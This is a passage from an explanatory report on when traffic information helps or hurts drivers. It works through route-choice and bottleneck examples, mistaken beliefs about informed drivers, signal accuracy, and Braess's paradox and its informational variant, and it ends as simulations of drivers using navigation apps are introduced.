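When half of all drivers are informed, route 1 takes 22.81 minutes on normal days and 26.2 after an incident, an average of 23.49. Route 2 takes 23.38 and 26.2, an average of 23.94. An uninformed driver on route 2 could therefore save 0.45 minutes (27 seconds) a trip by switching to route 1, and stays only because they believe route 1 also averages 23.94. If uninformed drivers had correct beliefs, this traffic pattern would not be an equilibrium. They would switch to route 1 until it carried 4 thousand vehicles on normal days and the two roads took equally long.

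Correct beliefs give two regimes, one below the equal-cost share of 32 percent and one above it.

| | Correct belief | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-cost share | 32% | 80% |
| Socially best share | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| Average trip at the socially best share (minutes) | 23.637 | 23.597 |
| Average trip, nobody informed (minutes) | 23.941 | 23.941 |
| Average trip, everybody informed (minutes) | 23.640 | 23.640 |

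The two beliefs give the same result when no drivers are informed, because there is nobody to misjudge, and when all drivers are informed, because no uninformed drivers remain to hold either belief. Under both beliefs, informed drivers do no better as their number grows, their advantage eventually disappears, and the socially best share of informed drivers is never above the equal-cost share.

The wide gap between those two shares depends on the mistaken belief. With correct beliefs, 1.6 thousand informed drivers are enough to end their own advantage, because the uninformed supply the rest of route 1's traffic. With the mistaken belief, the uninformed all leave route 1 before the advantage ends, so it takes 4 thousand informed drivers to fill the route by themselves on normal days.

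The mistake also makes the average trip slightly shorter. At the socially best share, it is 2.4 seconds shorter than the best average with correct beliefs, and about one second longer than under a planner who knows the state. Drivers left to themselves overuse route 1, and some avoid it when they overestimate its delays. Sekar, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks*, found a similar effect in a model without incidents, where drivers misjudge the cost of congestion by some factor. Congestion falls when they overestimate that cost and grows when they underestimate it. On the two-route network, the improvement comes at the expense of the 1.19 thousand uninformed drivers on route 2, who still take 23.94 minutes, the same as without the app.

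### Slight mistakes and complete ones

Economists know this kind of mistake from other settings. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes players who correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The name comes from the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to overpay because they forget that everyone who bid less probably had worse news about the item.

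In Eyster and Rabin's simplest example, a seller offers a used car for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer, and only the seller knows which. Only the owner of a worthless car would agree to the price, but a buyer who overlooks this thinks the average car is worth $1,500, and buys. Eyster and Rabin call a player fully cursed if they completely ignore how other players' actions depend on what those players know, as the uninformed drivers of Liu and colleagues do.

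Eyster and Rabin also allow for partial mistakes, with a weight χ between 0 (no mistake) and 1 (fully cursed). In nearly all the experiments they analysed, any positive weight up to 0.6 fitted the data better than a weight of zero.

In the two-route network, the equal-cost share is 80 percent for every weight above zero. When everyone is informed, the routes take the same time in each state, so uninformed drivers who overestimate route 1's delay even slightly will all avoid it, which again leaves the informed to fill the road alone. But when the overestimate is slight, so is the advantage of having the app. With a weight of 0.1, the uninformed on route 2 lose only about 3 seconds a trip over most of the range up to 80 percent. The socially best share stays between 28 and about 30 percent whatever the weight.

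So the equal-cost share is fragile, and a planner should pay more attention to the size of the advantage than to the share at which it reaches zero. The result also weakens one defence of the model. Uninformed drivers who are unsure how accurate the app is would put some probability on its being good, which amounts to a partial mistake. Treating alerts and incidents as wholly unrelated would require a definite, and rather odd, belief that the app is useless.

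### Would drivers notice?

We might expect a commuter who drives the same roads for years to discover the mistake. *Information, Rational Expectations and Network Equilibria* (Kobayashi, 1994) justified models with correct expectations this way, treating those expectations as the limit of what drivers learn over repeated trips.

On the two-route network, uninformed drivers learn little from their own trips. A driver who always takes route 2 expects an average of 23.94 minutes and gets it. Nothing contradicts the driver's belief unless they try route 1, or find out afterwards which days had incidents and see that route 2 was always busy on those days. A driver on route 1 also expects 23.94 minutes but averages 23.49, which is no reason to leave. Yet the model's results depend on uninformed drivers abandoning route 1 as the informed share grows. This is the least plausible part of the model,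 and it produces the 80 percent.

Published travel times would correct the mistake sooner. Wu and Amin (2019), in *Learning an Unknown Network State in Routing Games*, modelled a public information service that observes traffic and travel times on every road in use, updates its estimate of the network's condition by Bayes' rule and broadcasts it to everyone. They proved that the estimates settle down and that travellers end up with accurate travel times for the roads they use, though possibly not for roads that nobody uses. The unknown condition in their network is lasting, as after a bridge collapse, whereas in the example here a crash may happen on any day. But both routes in the example carry traffic on every kind of day, so a service that reported their average times would make the mistake unlikely.

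Eyster and Rabin suggest that for a mistake of this kind to last, people would have to see how others act but not how well they do, and give no thought to others' reasons. Someone who knows the traffic counts for both roads but not the travel times is in roughly this position. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) builds on a related idea, that people are more likely to ignore what others' actions reveal when they have not seen those actions. A driver who picks a route at home is therefore more likely to make this error than one who sees many cars turning off ahead.

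Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether people keep making this mistake. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, note that the winner's curse survives high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among very experienced bidders. In one study they describe, construction managers who bid for contracts for a living did no better than students, probably because their rules of thumb did not carry over to the laboratory. They also point out that it is hard to assume both the mistake and a settled equilibrium, because people experienced enough to predict how others behave should also notice that the mistake leaves them worse off. All of this evidence comes from auctions and trading games, where players can see the money they lose by making the mistake, while a driver on route 2 loses 27 seconds without any sign of it.

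For commuters on familiar roads with published travel times, it is better to assume that uninformed travellers hold the correct belief about informed ones. The mistaken belief is the better assumption for visitors and occasional drivers, and for the first months of a new app, before anyone has learned how its users behave.

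## What if the information is inaccurate, or travellers can also change when and whether they travel?

In most of the examples so far, every message about an incident is true and every traveller makes the trip at the usual time. Emmerink and colleagues list measurement errors, transmission delays and gaps between updates among the reasons why no information system for drivers can be perfect. People who hear of a crash before they leave home may also set off earlier, or not travel at all.

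### Travel time as a function of belief

Suppose that every driver sees the same message, for example on a sign above the road, and knows how reliable it is. All drivers then hold the same belief about the probability of an incident, q, and choose routes as if q were the prior. In the capacity-incident example they expect route 1 to take 19 + (1 + 2q)f minutes, which equals route 2's 31 − 2f when f = 12/(3 + 2q). The same calculation for the other two examples gives these expected travel times:

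capacity incident: 31 − 24/(3 + 2q) minutes

fixed delay: 23 + 4q minutes

shared disruption: G/4 + 1/2 + 1/(4G) time units,

where G = 1 + 2q is the average value of g that drivers expect.

A message cannot change how often incidents happen, so the beliefs it produces must average out to the prior. If an alert raises q on some days, the lack of an alert lowers it on the others. A more accurate signal pushes the two beliefs further apart. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a public signal as a way of splitting the prior into several beliefs, and finds the expected cost by averaging the equilibrium cost at each belief.

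The effect of accuracy on the average trip depends on how travel time curves as the belief q rises. If the curve is concave (it gets flatter), accuracy shortens the average trip, because the average travel time over two separated beliefs is lower than the travel time at the prior. If the curve is convex (it gets steeper), accuracy lengthens the average trip, and if it is a straight line, accuracy makes no difference.

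Take again the app that is right 80 percent of the time, whose alerts, on 32 percent of days, raise q from 1/5 to 1/2. On the other 68 percent of days q falls to 1/17, or about 6 percent. In the capacity incident, drivers expect 25 minutes after an alert and 23.302 minutes without one, so the average trip takes

0.32 × 25 + 0.68 × 23.302 = 23.845 minutes.

The table gives the average trip for public signals of different accuracy. A signal that is right half the time tells drivers nothing.

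| Accuracy of the public signal | Capacity incident (minutes) | Fixed delay (minutes) | Shared disruption (time units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.941 | 23.800 | 1.125 |
| 60% | 23.931 | 23.800 | 1.126 |
| 80% | 23.845 | 23.800 | 1.137 |
| 90% | 23.762 | 23.800 | 1.149 |
| 100% | 23.640 | 23.800 | 1.167 |

In the capacity incident, a public signal that is 80 percent accurate saves 32 percent as much time as a perfect one would. If only one driver had the signal, that driver would keep 60 percent of the gain from a perfect one, 41 seconds out of 68. The lone driver's gain is proportional to how far the accuracy exceeds 50 percent. The gain from a public signal grows roughly with the square of that difference, because fewer drivers change route in response to a less accurate signal, and the signal is less often right when they do.

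The capacity-incident curve flattens because drivers leave route 1 as q rises, so each further increase in q affects fewer vehicles. In the snow example, drivers who expect worse congestion spread more evenly over the two routes, which offsets part of the extra delay. At G = 1 it offsets all of it, so a slight worry about snow doesn't lengthen anyone's expected trip. As traffic approaches an even split, spreading further helps less, and the snow curve steepens.

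With a fixed delay, travel time rises in a straight line with q, the probability drivers assign to an incident, only while they use both routes. If the delay is 30 minutes instead of 6, travel time is 23 + 20q until q reaches 0.4, when the last drivers leave route 1, and then stays at 31 minutes. Informing everyone cut the average trip from 27 minutes to 24.6 because of this bend. An app that is 60 percent accurate would not change the average, since neither of its messages raises q to 0.4. One that is 80 percent accurate would cut it to 26.4 minutes.

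Griesbach and colleagues give an example that qualifies the earlier suggestion that incidents on a single road are safe to announce. One unit of traffic divides between two routes, and the travel time on each is the square of its traffic. One route, equally likely to be either, takes an extra unit of time. If drivers know which one, they all take the other, and the trip takes 1. If they don't, they split evenly and the average trip takes 3/4. If drivers believe the disruption is on a given route with probability q, travel time is 1 − q + q², which is convex. Full information therefore lengthens the average trip by a third, even though the disruption never affects both routes, because travel time rises more and more steeply as traffic crowds onto the clear route.

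All this assumes that drivers discount an unreliable message by the right amount. If drivers in the capacity incident treated the 80 percent app as always right, too many would leave route 1 after a false alarm and too many would stay on it after a missed incident. The average trip would then be 1.8 seconds shorter than with no app, instead of 5.8 seconds shorter. Emmerink and colleagues assume that drivers know how often each message is right. They argue that a service cannot consistently mislead people, because drivers who know the network ignore guidance they don't find credible.

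### The morning queue

The models so far let drivers choose a route but not a departure time. The standard model of departure times comes from the economist William Vickrey, and *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) presents it without route choice. Commuters pass through a single bottleneck, such as a bridge, that lets a fixed number of vehicles through per hour. They all want to arrive at the same moment but can't, so some arrive early, some arrive late and most queue. In equilibrium, no commuter can do better by leaving at another time.

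For example, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The value of partial and full pre-trip information under stochastic demand*, use 5,000 commuters and a bottleneck that handles 6,000 vehicles an hour, so it takes 50 minutes for everyone to get through. Queuing for an hour costs a commuter 6.4 units of money, arriving an hour early costs 3.9 and arriving an hour late costs 15.21. Arriving a minute early is therefore as bad as queuing for 0.61 minutes, and arriving a minute late is as bad as queuing for 2.38 minutes.

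The first commuter and the last one meet no queue, so each pays only for arriving at the wrong time. They arrive 50 minutes apart, and their costs must be equal. The first therefore arrives 39.8 minutes early and the last 10.2 minutes late, and each bears a cost equal to 24.3 minutes of queuing. Everybody else bears the same cost in some mixture, and a commuter who arrives exactly on time queues for 24.3 minutes. In general the cost per commuter is

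βγ/(β + γ) × N/s,

where β and γ are the costs of being early and late, N is the number of commuters and s is the capacity.

Suppose an incident halves capacity for the whole morning on one day in five. If everyone knows before leaving whether it is an incident day, the cost is 24.3 on normal days and 48.5 on incident days, an average of 29.1.

If nobody knows it, commuters leave earlier as a precaution. The last one now sets off exactly when work starts. On a normal day the queue has gone by then and this commuter arrives on time, ignoring the uncongested part of the drive, which is the same for everyone. After an incident a queue remains, and every minute in it is also a minute late. If the first commuter leaves x minutes before work starts, the two have equal expected costs when

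0.61x = 0.2 × (1 + 2.38) × (100 − x),

which gives x = 52.6 and a cost of 32.0. Perfect information for everybody therefore saves 2.9 minutes of queuing per commuter, or 9 percent.

Noisy information can do the opposite. The table gives the average cost when everyone receives the same signal and knows how accurate it is.

| Accuracy of the public signal | Expected cost per commuter (minutes of queuing) |
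|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 32.0 |
| 60% | 32.5 |
| 80% | 32.2 |
| 90% | 31.2 |
| 100% | 29.1 |

In this example a signal must be right about 82 percent of the time to do any good. The problem with an 80 percent signal is that an alert means only an even chance of an incident, but lateness is so costly that commuters guard against it almost as if the incident were certain. Their cost rises to 44.8, compared with 48.5 when an incident is certain. On half of alert days there is no incident and the precaution is unnecessary.

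The cost curve rises gently until commuters put the probability of an incident at about 18 percent, then much more steeply until it levels off at about 70 percent. The bend at 18 percent, where commuters stop leaving after the start of work, makes the curve locally convex. When incidents happen on one day in five, the prior lies almost on this bend, which is the worst place for a weak signal. If they happened on two days in five, the 80 percent signal would cut the cost from 42.0 to 37.7.

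Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey (1991), in *Does providing information to drivers reduce traffic congestion?*, modelled a morning rush hour in which commuters choose both a departure time and one of two routes with uncertain capacities. In their model, giving all drivers perfect information about the capacities lowers their expected costs, but imperfect information may not, because it can shift departure times in a way that worsens congestion.

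### Knowing only half of what matters

Wu, Wang and colleagues let both the capacity and the number of commuters vary from day to day. Only the ratio of commuters to capacity matters, because it is the time needed to get everyone through. They proved that telling commuters both numbers never raises expected costs, whatever the probabilities.

The reason is easiest to see when some commuters still leave after the start of work. The cost without information is then the full-information cost averaged over only the worst γ/(α + γ) of days, where α is the cost of queuing. With the numbers above, that is the worst 70 percent. This average can't be below the average over all days, and the two are equal only if the full-information cost is the same every day. For instance, if demand and capacity always fell together by the same proportion, their ratio would never change and information would be worthless.

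Telling commuters only demand or only capacity is riskier than telling them both. It never raises expected costs when the two are independent, and when they are strongly correlated, knowing one is nearly as good as knowing both. The harm arises at moderate correlation, where either one alone is an unreliable guide to the ratio of demand to capacity. Reports of capacity, the closest thing in this model to an incident alert, can raise costs only when demand fluctuates by a larger proportion than capacity does. Reports of demand are more often harmful. Adding the missing number always lowers costs or leaves them unchanged, even where the first number raised them.

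Wu, Wang and colleagues also describe work by Yu and others (2021) in which inaccurate information about a bottleneck could be better than accurate information if commuters complied with it. This does not conflict with the calculations above, because commuters there weigh each message by its reliability, whereas people who simply follow instructions can be steered, at least while they keep following them.

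### When only some commuters know

All commuters in these models receive the same message. Khan and Amin (2018), in *Bottleneck model with heterogeneous information*, instead studied a bottleneck with two groups, one that learns whether there has been an incident and one that knows only how often incidents happen. Much as with two routes, informed commuters have lower costs than uninformed ones when the informed share is small, but this advantage shrinks as the share grows and is zero above a threshold. Khan's thesis on the same model, *Value of heterogeneous information in stochastically congestible facilities* (2017), adds that the total pattern of departures stays the same beyond the threshold, although the model does not determine which group leaves when.

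Informing too many commuters raises total cost more at Khan's bottleneck than in the two-route capacity incident. Total cost is always lowest when some commuters are uninformed, and Khan puts the difference between that minimum and the cost with everybody informed at up to 20 percent under realistic conditions. In the two-route incident the difference was a fraction of a second. The share of commuters who should be informed rises as the bottleneck becomes less reliable.

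Informing everyone is better than informing no one, but informing only some commuters is better still. The numerical example suggests a reason. On a normal day, the longest queue is 14 minutes when nobody is informed and 24 minutes when everyone knows that the road is clear, because uninformed commuters spread out their departures in case there is an incident. They arrive early more often than they need to, but everybody who passes through benefits from the shorter queue. Informing only some commuters can keep part of that benefit while letting the informed adjust to incidents. This explanation is an interpretation of the result, not a step in Khan and Amin's proof.

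### Two routes and a departure time

With a single bottleneck, the uncongested driving time can be ignored because it is the same whenever people leave, but with two routes it matters. Han, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *The value of pre-trip information on departure time and route choice*, model two routes, each with a bottleneck, and let both the capacities and the uncongested driving times vary at random. Full and accurate information lowers expected travel costs if only the capacities vary, but can raise them if the driving times vary too.

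The direction of the effect depends on

- how closely conditions on the two routes are correlated,
- how often capacity drops and by how much, and
- how free-flow time and capacity are related on each route.

After severe drops in capacity, full information is more likely to help, even when it is not completely accurate.

We can work out the role of the last condition from the simpler model. When everyone knows the state, the cost of using a bottleneck rises linearly with the number of commuters, and it rises more slowly when capacity is larger. Traffic therefore divides between two such routes exactly as it does between two roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic. On those roads, informing everyone about the closure that diverts route 1's traffic onto a long, empty road raises the average trip from 24 minutes to 24.4. The bottleneck equivalent is a route whose free-flow time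 goes up on the days when its capacity is large, which is the reverse of what a crash normally does.

In a laboratory experiment by Han, Yang and colleagues, *Commuting departure time choice under stochastic demand*, people chose when to leave while the number of commuters varied at random, and they received different amounts of feedback. More feedback could lead to worse outcomes. It may have led more participants to leave early, and even a small increase in the number of people who prefer to leave early could add to congestion when demand was high. Participants received the feedback after each choice, not before the trip as with an incident alert, so the result is more relevant to learning than to incident news.

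### Drivers who can stay at home

If we remove route 2 from the capacity-incident example and suppose that people differ in how much a trip on route 1 is worth to them, we get a single road like that of Emmerink and colleagues, on which people decide each day whether to drive. The numbers stay the same. The keenest person would accept a drive of up to 31 minutes, and this maximum falls by 2 minutes with each thousand people, in order of keenness. If f thousand people drive, the last of them will accept up to 31 − 2f minutes, the same expression as the travel time on route 2 in the original example.

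All the earlier traffic figures for route 1 therefore still hold. Informing everybody cuts the expected travel time from 23.94 to 23.64 minutes, even though the average number of drivers rises from 3,530 to 3,680.

These results follow the pattern of Emmerink and colleagues' model, in which information also never lowers the expected number of drivers. But total travel time is a misleading measure when people can choose whether to drive. In the example, informing all drivers raises their total time on the road by 2 percent because more people choose to drive, yet nobody is worse off. Emmerink and colleagues therefore judge information by welfare, which is the value of the trips people make minus their travel costs.

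In the example, travellers can gain from other people's decisions and from their own. The 2,400 keenest people drive whether or not there is an incident, so they gain only from other people's decisions. They lose 28 seconds on normal days, when others join them, and save 3 minutes 23 seconds after an incident, when others stay away, for an average gain of 18 seconds. Somebody who was just undecided about driving gains about 45 seconds by making a better choice, which is to drive on normal days and stay at home after an incident. People who value the trip at less than 23 minutes never drive and gain nothing.

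In numerical experiments by Emmerink and colleagues, information produced between 0 and 40 percent of the gain over no information that a planner could achieve by setting the best number of drivers in each state. A toll that varied with conditions could match the planner's result. In the example here, information produces about 40 percent of that gain. It raises net benefits from 12.5 to 14.0 thousand minutes an hour, while the planner would raise them to 16.2 thousand. Information can't produce the rest because of the congestion externality.

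Information captured a larger share of the possible gain when incidents were more severe. The share also grew with the number of informed drivers, though each additional informed driver added less. Information was most effective when demand responded moderately to the cost of driving. If hardly anyone changes plans, information can capture more than 40 percent of the possible gain, but that gain is close to zero.

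When drivers can choose to stay at home, informing everyone also helps in the fixed-delay incident, where it achieved nothing on two routes. With the same numbers on a single road, the average number of drivers is 3,600 and the expected trip takes 23.8 minutes, whether or not drivers are informed. Information still raises net benefits from 12.96 to 13.6 thousand minutes an hour, because trips move from incident days to normal days, when they take less time, and the people who give up a trip after an incident are those who value it least.

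In Emmerink and colleagues' model, even poor information is better than none, and better information is better still, as long as it is not biased. This is much more reassuring than the bottleneck result. Drivers in their model can respond to a doubtful message only by travelling or staying away, while drivers at a bottleneck can also bunch together in time.

In Arnott's *Information and Usage of Congestible Facilities Under Free Access*, people decide both whether and when to use a facility, while its capacity and the demand for it fluctuate. Perfect information gives higher expected welfare than none, but imperfect information can lower welfare by concentrating arrivals, even though people can choose to stay away. Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey found in 1999 that information can reduce welfare when capacity is random and the number of trips depends on their cost, according to Wu, Wang and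 colleagues.

Arnott also found that perfect information raises the best capacity for the road when the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which trips fall when their cost rises by one percent, is less than one, but not otherwise. So where few people would change their plans, good information is a reason to build a bigger road.

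## Does the shape of the network decide whether information can hurt?

The examples so far have had one or two routes. On real networks, routes cross and share roads, and even the news that one more road is open can lengthen the trip of everyone who hears it. The reason is Braess's paradox, named after the German mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that a new road can slow every driver on a network even if no extra traffic appears.

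### A new road that slows everyone

As in earlier examples, a fixed road always takes 60 minutes, and a crowding road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the fraction of all drivers on it. Everyone drives from Start to End through either North or South. The northern route is a crowding road followed by a fixed road, and the southern route is a fixed road followed by a crowding road. Drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 30 + 60 = 90 minutes.

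Now a link opens from North to South that takes no time. The crowding road from Start to North takes 60 minutes at worst, so nobody has a reason to take the fixed road from Start to South. For the same reason, nobody takes the fixed road from North to End. Everyone therefore goes from Start to North, across the link to South, and on to End. Both crowding roads fill up and the trip takes 120 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would save no time, because it now takes 120 minutes too.

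In Braess's own example, adding a road lengthened the trips of six cars from 83 minutes to 92 (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020, *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*). Bittihn and Schadschneider also cite reports of real traffic that improved after a road closed.

The paradox depends on how much traffic there is. If traffic is D times its original level, trips take 60 + 30D minutes without the link. With the link they take 120D minutes up to D = 1, and 120 minutes from there to D = 2, where drivers stop using the link. The link shortens trips when traffic is below two thirds of its original level, lengthens them between two thirds and twice that level, and makes no difference above that. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) describes earlier work showing that, on Braess's network, the paradox occurs only in an intermediate range of traffic. It also cites a 2006 proof by Valiant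 and Roughgarden that the paradox is likely in a natural model of large random networks.

Suppose, in the same example, that the link was there all along but drivers thought it was closed, which is how *On Information Controls* (Gu and Zhang, 2026) presents the paradox. The first driver to learn that the link is open makes the trip in 60 minutes instead of 90. Once everybody knows, the trip takes them all 120 minutes. The relative value of the news is 30 minutes for that first driver, and its social value is −30 minutes a trip.

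### Drivers who know different roads

In this example every driver gets the information. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when only some drivers do. In its model, each group of drivers knows a set of roads and can use only routes made up entirely of those roads. There is no uncertainty about travel times, so the groups differ only in which roads they know.

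In equilibrium, each group uses only the quickest routes it knows. Acemoglu and colleagues call this an information constrained Wardrop equilibrium. Using the kind of potential function that Wu and colleagues used for incident news, they proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that each road's travel time is the same in all of them.

The informational Braess paradox occurs when one group of travellers learns of additional roads, nobody else's knowledge changes, and that group's trip then takes longer. If there is only one group, this is Braess's original paradox.

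In one of their examples, scaled here to minutes and thousands of vehicles, two pairs of parallel roads lie end to end and a bypass runs around both.

```
          A         C
        /---\     /---\
   Start     Middle    End
     |  \---/     \---/  |
     |    B         D    |
     +---------E---------+
```

With f thousand vehicles on a road, the travel times in minutes are

A: 5f

B: 7.5 + 10f

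C: 13.33f

D: 20

E: 10f.

There are 3,250 commuters, who know roads B, C and E, and 1,000 locals, who know A, D and E. The locals all take A and then D. Of the commuters, 750 take B and then C, and the other 2,500 take the bypass. Every trip takes 25 minutes.

Then the commuters learn that road A exists. The first to try it saves 10 minutes, because A takes 5 minutes and B takes 15. But once they all know about A, traffic settles as follows.

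| Road | Vehicles before (thousand) | Time before (minutes) | Vehicles after (thousand) | Time after (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 5.0 | 1.50 | 7.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 15.0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 10.0 | 1.50 | 20.0 |
| D | 1.00 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| E | 2.50 | 25.0 | 2.75 | 27.5 |

Every trip now takes 27.5 minutes, so the commuters have lost 2.5 minutes by learning about a good road, and so have the locals.

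The problem comes from road D, which takes 20 minutes however many people use it. The locals used to drive on D, where they delayed nobody. When commuters crowded onto A, the locals moved to the bypass. The commuters who replaced them don't know about D, so they all go on to C, which slows down with every vehicle. Fewer drivers now pass through the middle than before, and the rest take the bypass.

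Giving everyone a complete map would not undo the damage. In the new pattern every route takes 27.5 minutes, including those some drivers don't know, so nobody would change route.

### Which networks rule it out

Acemoglu and colleagues found exactly which layouts make such a loss impossible. They start from *linearly independent* networks, in which every route contains at least one road that no other route uses. Any number of parallel roads between two places is an example. A *series of linearly independent networks* is one such network, or several joined end to end so that every driver passes through all of them in turn:

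```
          A         C
        /---\     /---\
   Start     Middle    End
        \---/     \---/
          B         D
```

This is the example network without its bypass. Each half is linearly independent, but the whole network is not, because each of its four routes shares both of its roads with other routes.

They prove that on a series of linearly independent networks, a group that learns of more roads never ends up with a longer trip, whatever the travel times, the amount of traffic and the roads each group knows. On every other network, learning of more roads lengthens the group's trip for some combination of travel times, traffic levels and sets of known roads.

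To prove the first direction, suppose that the newly informed group ended up with a longer trip. Every route it used before must now be slower, because the group still knows those routes and could have stayed on them. The same is true of any other group whose trip got longer. A group whose trip did not get longer can't now be using a route that became slower, because it knew that route before, when it was quicker, and would have taken it then.

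The routes that became slower therefore carry no more traffic in total than before. If the routes are parallel roads, at least one of the slower roads carries no more traffic than before, which is impossible because a road slows down only when its traffic grows. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the argument to every linearly independent network by induction on the number of roads. The argument then also holds for a chain of these networks, because the travel time for a chain is the sum of the times for its parts.

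The argument fails where routes share roads in other ways, because a route can then get slower while losing traffic. In the example, nobody takes B and then C any more, yet the time on that route rose from 25 minutes to 27.5 because C filled up with drivers coming from A.

To prove the other direction, Acemoglu and colleagues showed that every remaining network contains at least one of nine small networks, including Braess's network and the pairs of roads with a bypass. A loss is possible in each of the nine, and the same loss occurs in the larger network if nobody knows about its other roads.

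Acemoglu and colleagues point out that few real road networks are a series of linearly independent networks, and they conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. But the theorem guarantees only that some travel times would produce a loss. There are infinitely many such travel times, so the example is not an isolated case, but they leave open how likely these travel times are on a real network.

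**Comparison with Braess's paradox.** A network is *series-parallel* if it can be assembled from single roads by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. Milchtaich proved in 2006 that Braess's paradox is impossible on series-parallel networks and possible on all others. The network with the bypass is series-parallel, and Braess's network is not. Every series of linearly independent networks is series-parallel, but some series-parallel networks are not series of linearly independent networks, so learning about a road can hurt travellers on more networks than building one can.

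The extra cases arise because the other drivers also don't know every road. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if everyone else already knows every road, and the last group then learns all of them, that group can be worse off only if the network is not series-parallel. If the locals in the example had known all five roads from the start, giving the commuters a full map would have cut the commuters' time from 29 minutes to 27.5 and raised the locals' from 23 to 27.5.

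The theorem covers drivers who all make the same trip. *When does additional information lead to longer travel time in multi-origin-destination networks?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) settled the case of several origins and destinations, which Acemoglu and colleagues had left open. For information never to hurt, the roads that serve each origin-destination pair must still form a series of linearly independent networks. Where two pairs share roads, they must share whole sections, and each shared section must either have the same two end points for both pairs or be a ring. Drivers on a ring road therefore never lose by learning that they can also go the other way round, wherever they get on and off.

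Acemoglu and colleagues proved that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, selfish route choice makes total travel time at most 4/3 of the minimum, whether or not everyone knows every road. The minimum here is the lowest total a planner could achieve while sending each group only along routes it knows, so the limit leaves out time lost because drivers don't know some roads. The limit also applies only to the total, and one group can lose proportionally more. Suppose half of all drivers know only a road that slows with traffic, and the other half also know a road that always takes 60 minutes. In equilibrium, everyone takes 60 minutes. A planner would put the second half on the fixed road, which would cut the first half's time to 30 minutes.

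### Knowing that a road exists and knowing how slow it is

Two parallel routes form a linearly independent network, so a group of drivers on them can't lose by learning that the second route exists, but other drivers can. Suppose half of all drivers know only a road that always takes 60 minutes, and the other half also know a road that slows as more people use it. With only the second half using it, that road takes 30 minutes, and the average trip is 45 minutes. When the first half learn about it, everyone takes it and every trip lasts 60 minutes. The newly informed drivers are no worse off, but the others' trips take twice as long as before.

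Incident news, however, can hurt the group that receives it, even on two parallel routes. In the snow example, trips lengthened from 1.125 to 1.167 time units for the first third of drivers to learn the state.

We can see why the theorem doesn't prevent this by redrawing the incident model as a network. In the last drawing, let A and B be routes 1 and 2 on a normal day, and let C and D be the same routes on an incident day. If we multiply each travel time by the probability of that kind of day, the time from Start to End is a driver's expected travel time. Informed drivers can use any of the four combinations. Uninformed drivers have to choose the same route on both kinds of day, so they can use only A with C, or B with D.

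The redrawn network is a series of linearly independent networks, so information should not be able to hurt. But in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a driver who knows all four roads can combine them freely, so the model cannot represent one who knows all four but can use only two of the combinations. Theorems about which roads drivers know therefore don't carry over to news about delays, which needs separate results.

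### When full disclosure is the best public signal

Griesbach and colleagues studied drivers who all make the same trip on a network where travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic and incidents can add a fixed delay to any road. They proved that series-parallel networks are exactly those on which telling drivers the true state of the roads gives an average trip at least as short as any other public signal would, whatever the delays and their probabilities.

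The proof plots expected travel time against drivers' belief. For each set of roads that drivers might use, this plot is a straight line. On a series-parallel network, the equilibrium travel time is always the lowest of these lines. The minimum of several straight lines is a concave curve, so more accurate information never lengthens the average trip.

The simplest exception is Braess's network with an unreliable link. Suppose the link takes no time on half of all days and 60 minutes on the rest. If drivers don't know which kind of day it is, they expect the link to take 30 minutes. A trip over it would then take 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 minutes, no better than either of the other routes, so nobody uses it and everyone takes 90 minutes. If drivers know the state of the link, they avoid it on slow days and still take 90 minutes, but on clear days they all use it and take 120. Accurate information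 therefore raises the average trip from 90 to 105 minutes.

"Best public signal" is a limited claim, even where the theorem applies. In the fixed-delay example, telling everyone gave the same average as telling nobody, and telling a fifth of drivers was better than both. Changing any of the assumptions can also break the result on just two parallel roads:

- **Drivers with different options.** Half of the drivers in one example can use only the first road. Full disclosure gives an average trip of 60 minutes, and silence gives 52.5, because it keeps the other drivers off that road.
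- **Incidents that change the slope.** In another example, full disclosure again gives 60 minutes. A signal that sometimes reports the wrong state cuts this to 55.5.
- **Curved travel times.** In the earlier example where travel time was the square of traffic, full disclosure lengthened the average trip by a third.

Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand*, proved the same if-and-only-if result for news about how many people are travelling, again with linear travel times. In their opening example, drivers choose between a road that slows as it fills and one that always takes 50 minutes. On half of all days, only half of the drivers set out. Without news, everyone uses the first road, which takes 30 minutes on quiet days and 60 on busy ones. With news, some drivers switch to the other road on busy days, until both take 50 minutes,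 and total travel time over all days falls by 13 percent.

They also computed the best public signals on models of six real networks: Sioux Falls, eastern Massachusetts and four districts of Berlin. None is series-parallel, yet full disclosure was usually the best signal. This is some evidence that exceptions like the unreliable link are uncommon in practice, but it covers only news about demand and travel times that rise linearly with traffic.

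### Simulated drivers with live traffic information

Braess's paradox assumes that traffic reaches an equilibrium, but real drivers may never reach one. Bittihn and Schadschneider therefore simulated individual cars on Braess's network to find out whether drivers with modern traffic information would still end up in the slow pattern. Each road is a row of cells, and a car can move forward only if the cell ahead is empty, so queues form and spread much as they do on a real road. The cars make the same trip repeatedly.

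Some of the simulated drivers compare their average times on each route over their last 30 trips. Others use something like a navigation app, which estimates the time on each route from the number of cars currently on it. Drivers pick a route at random one time in ten, and otherwise switch only if the expected times differ noticeably.

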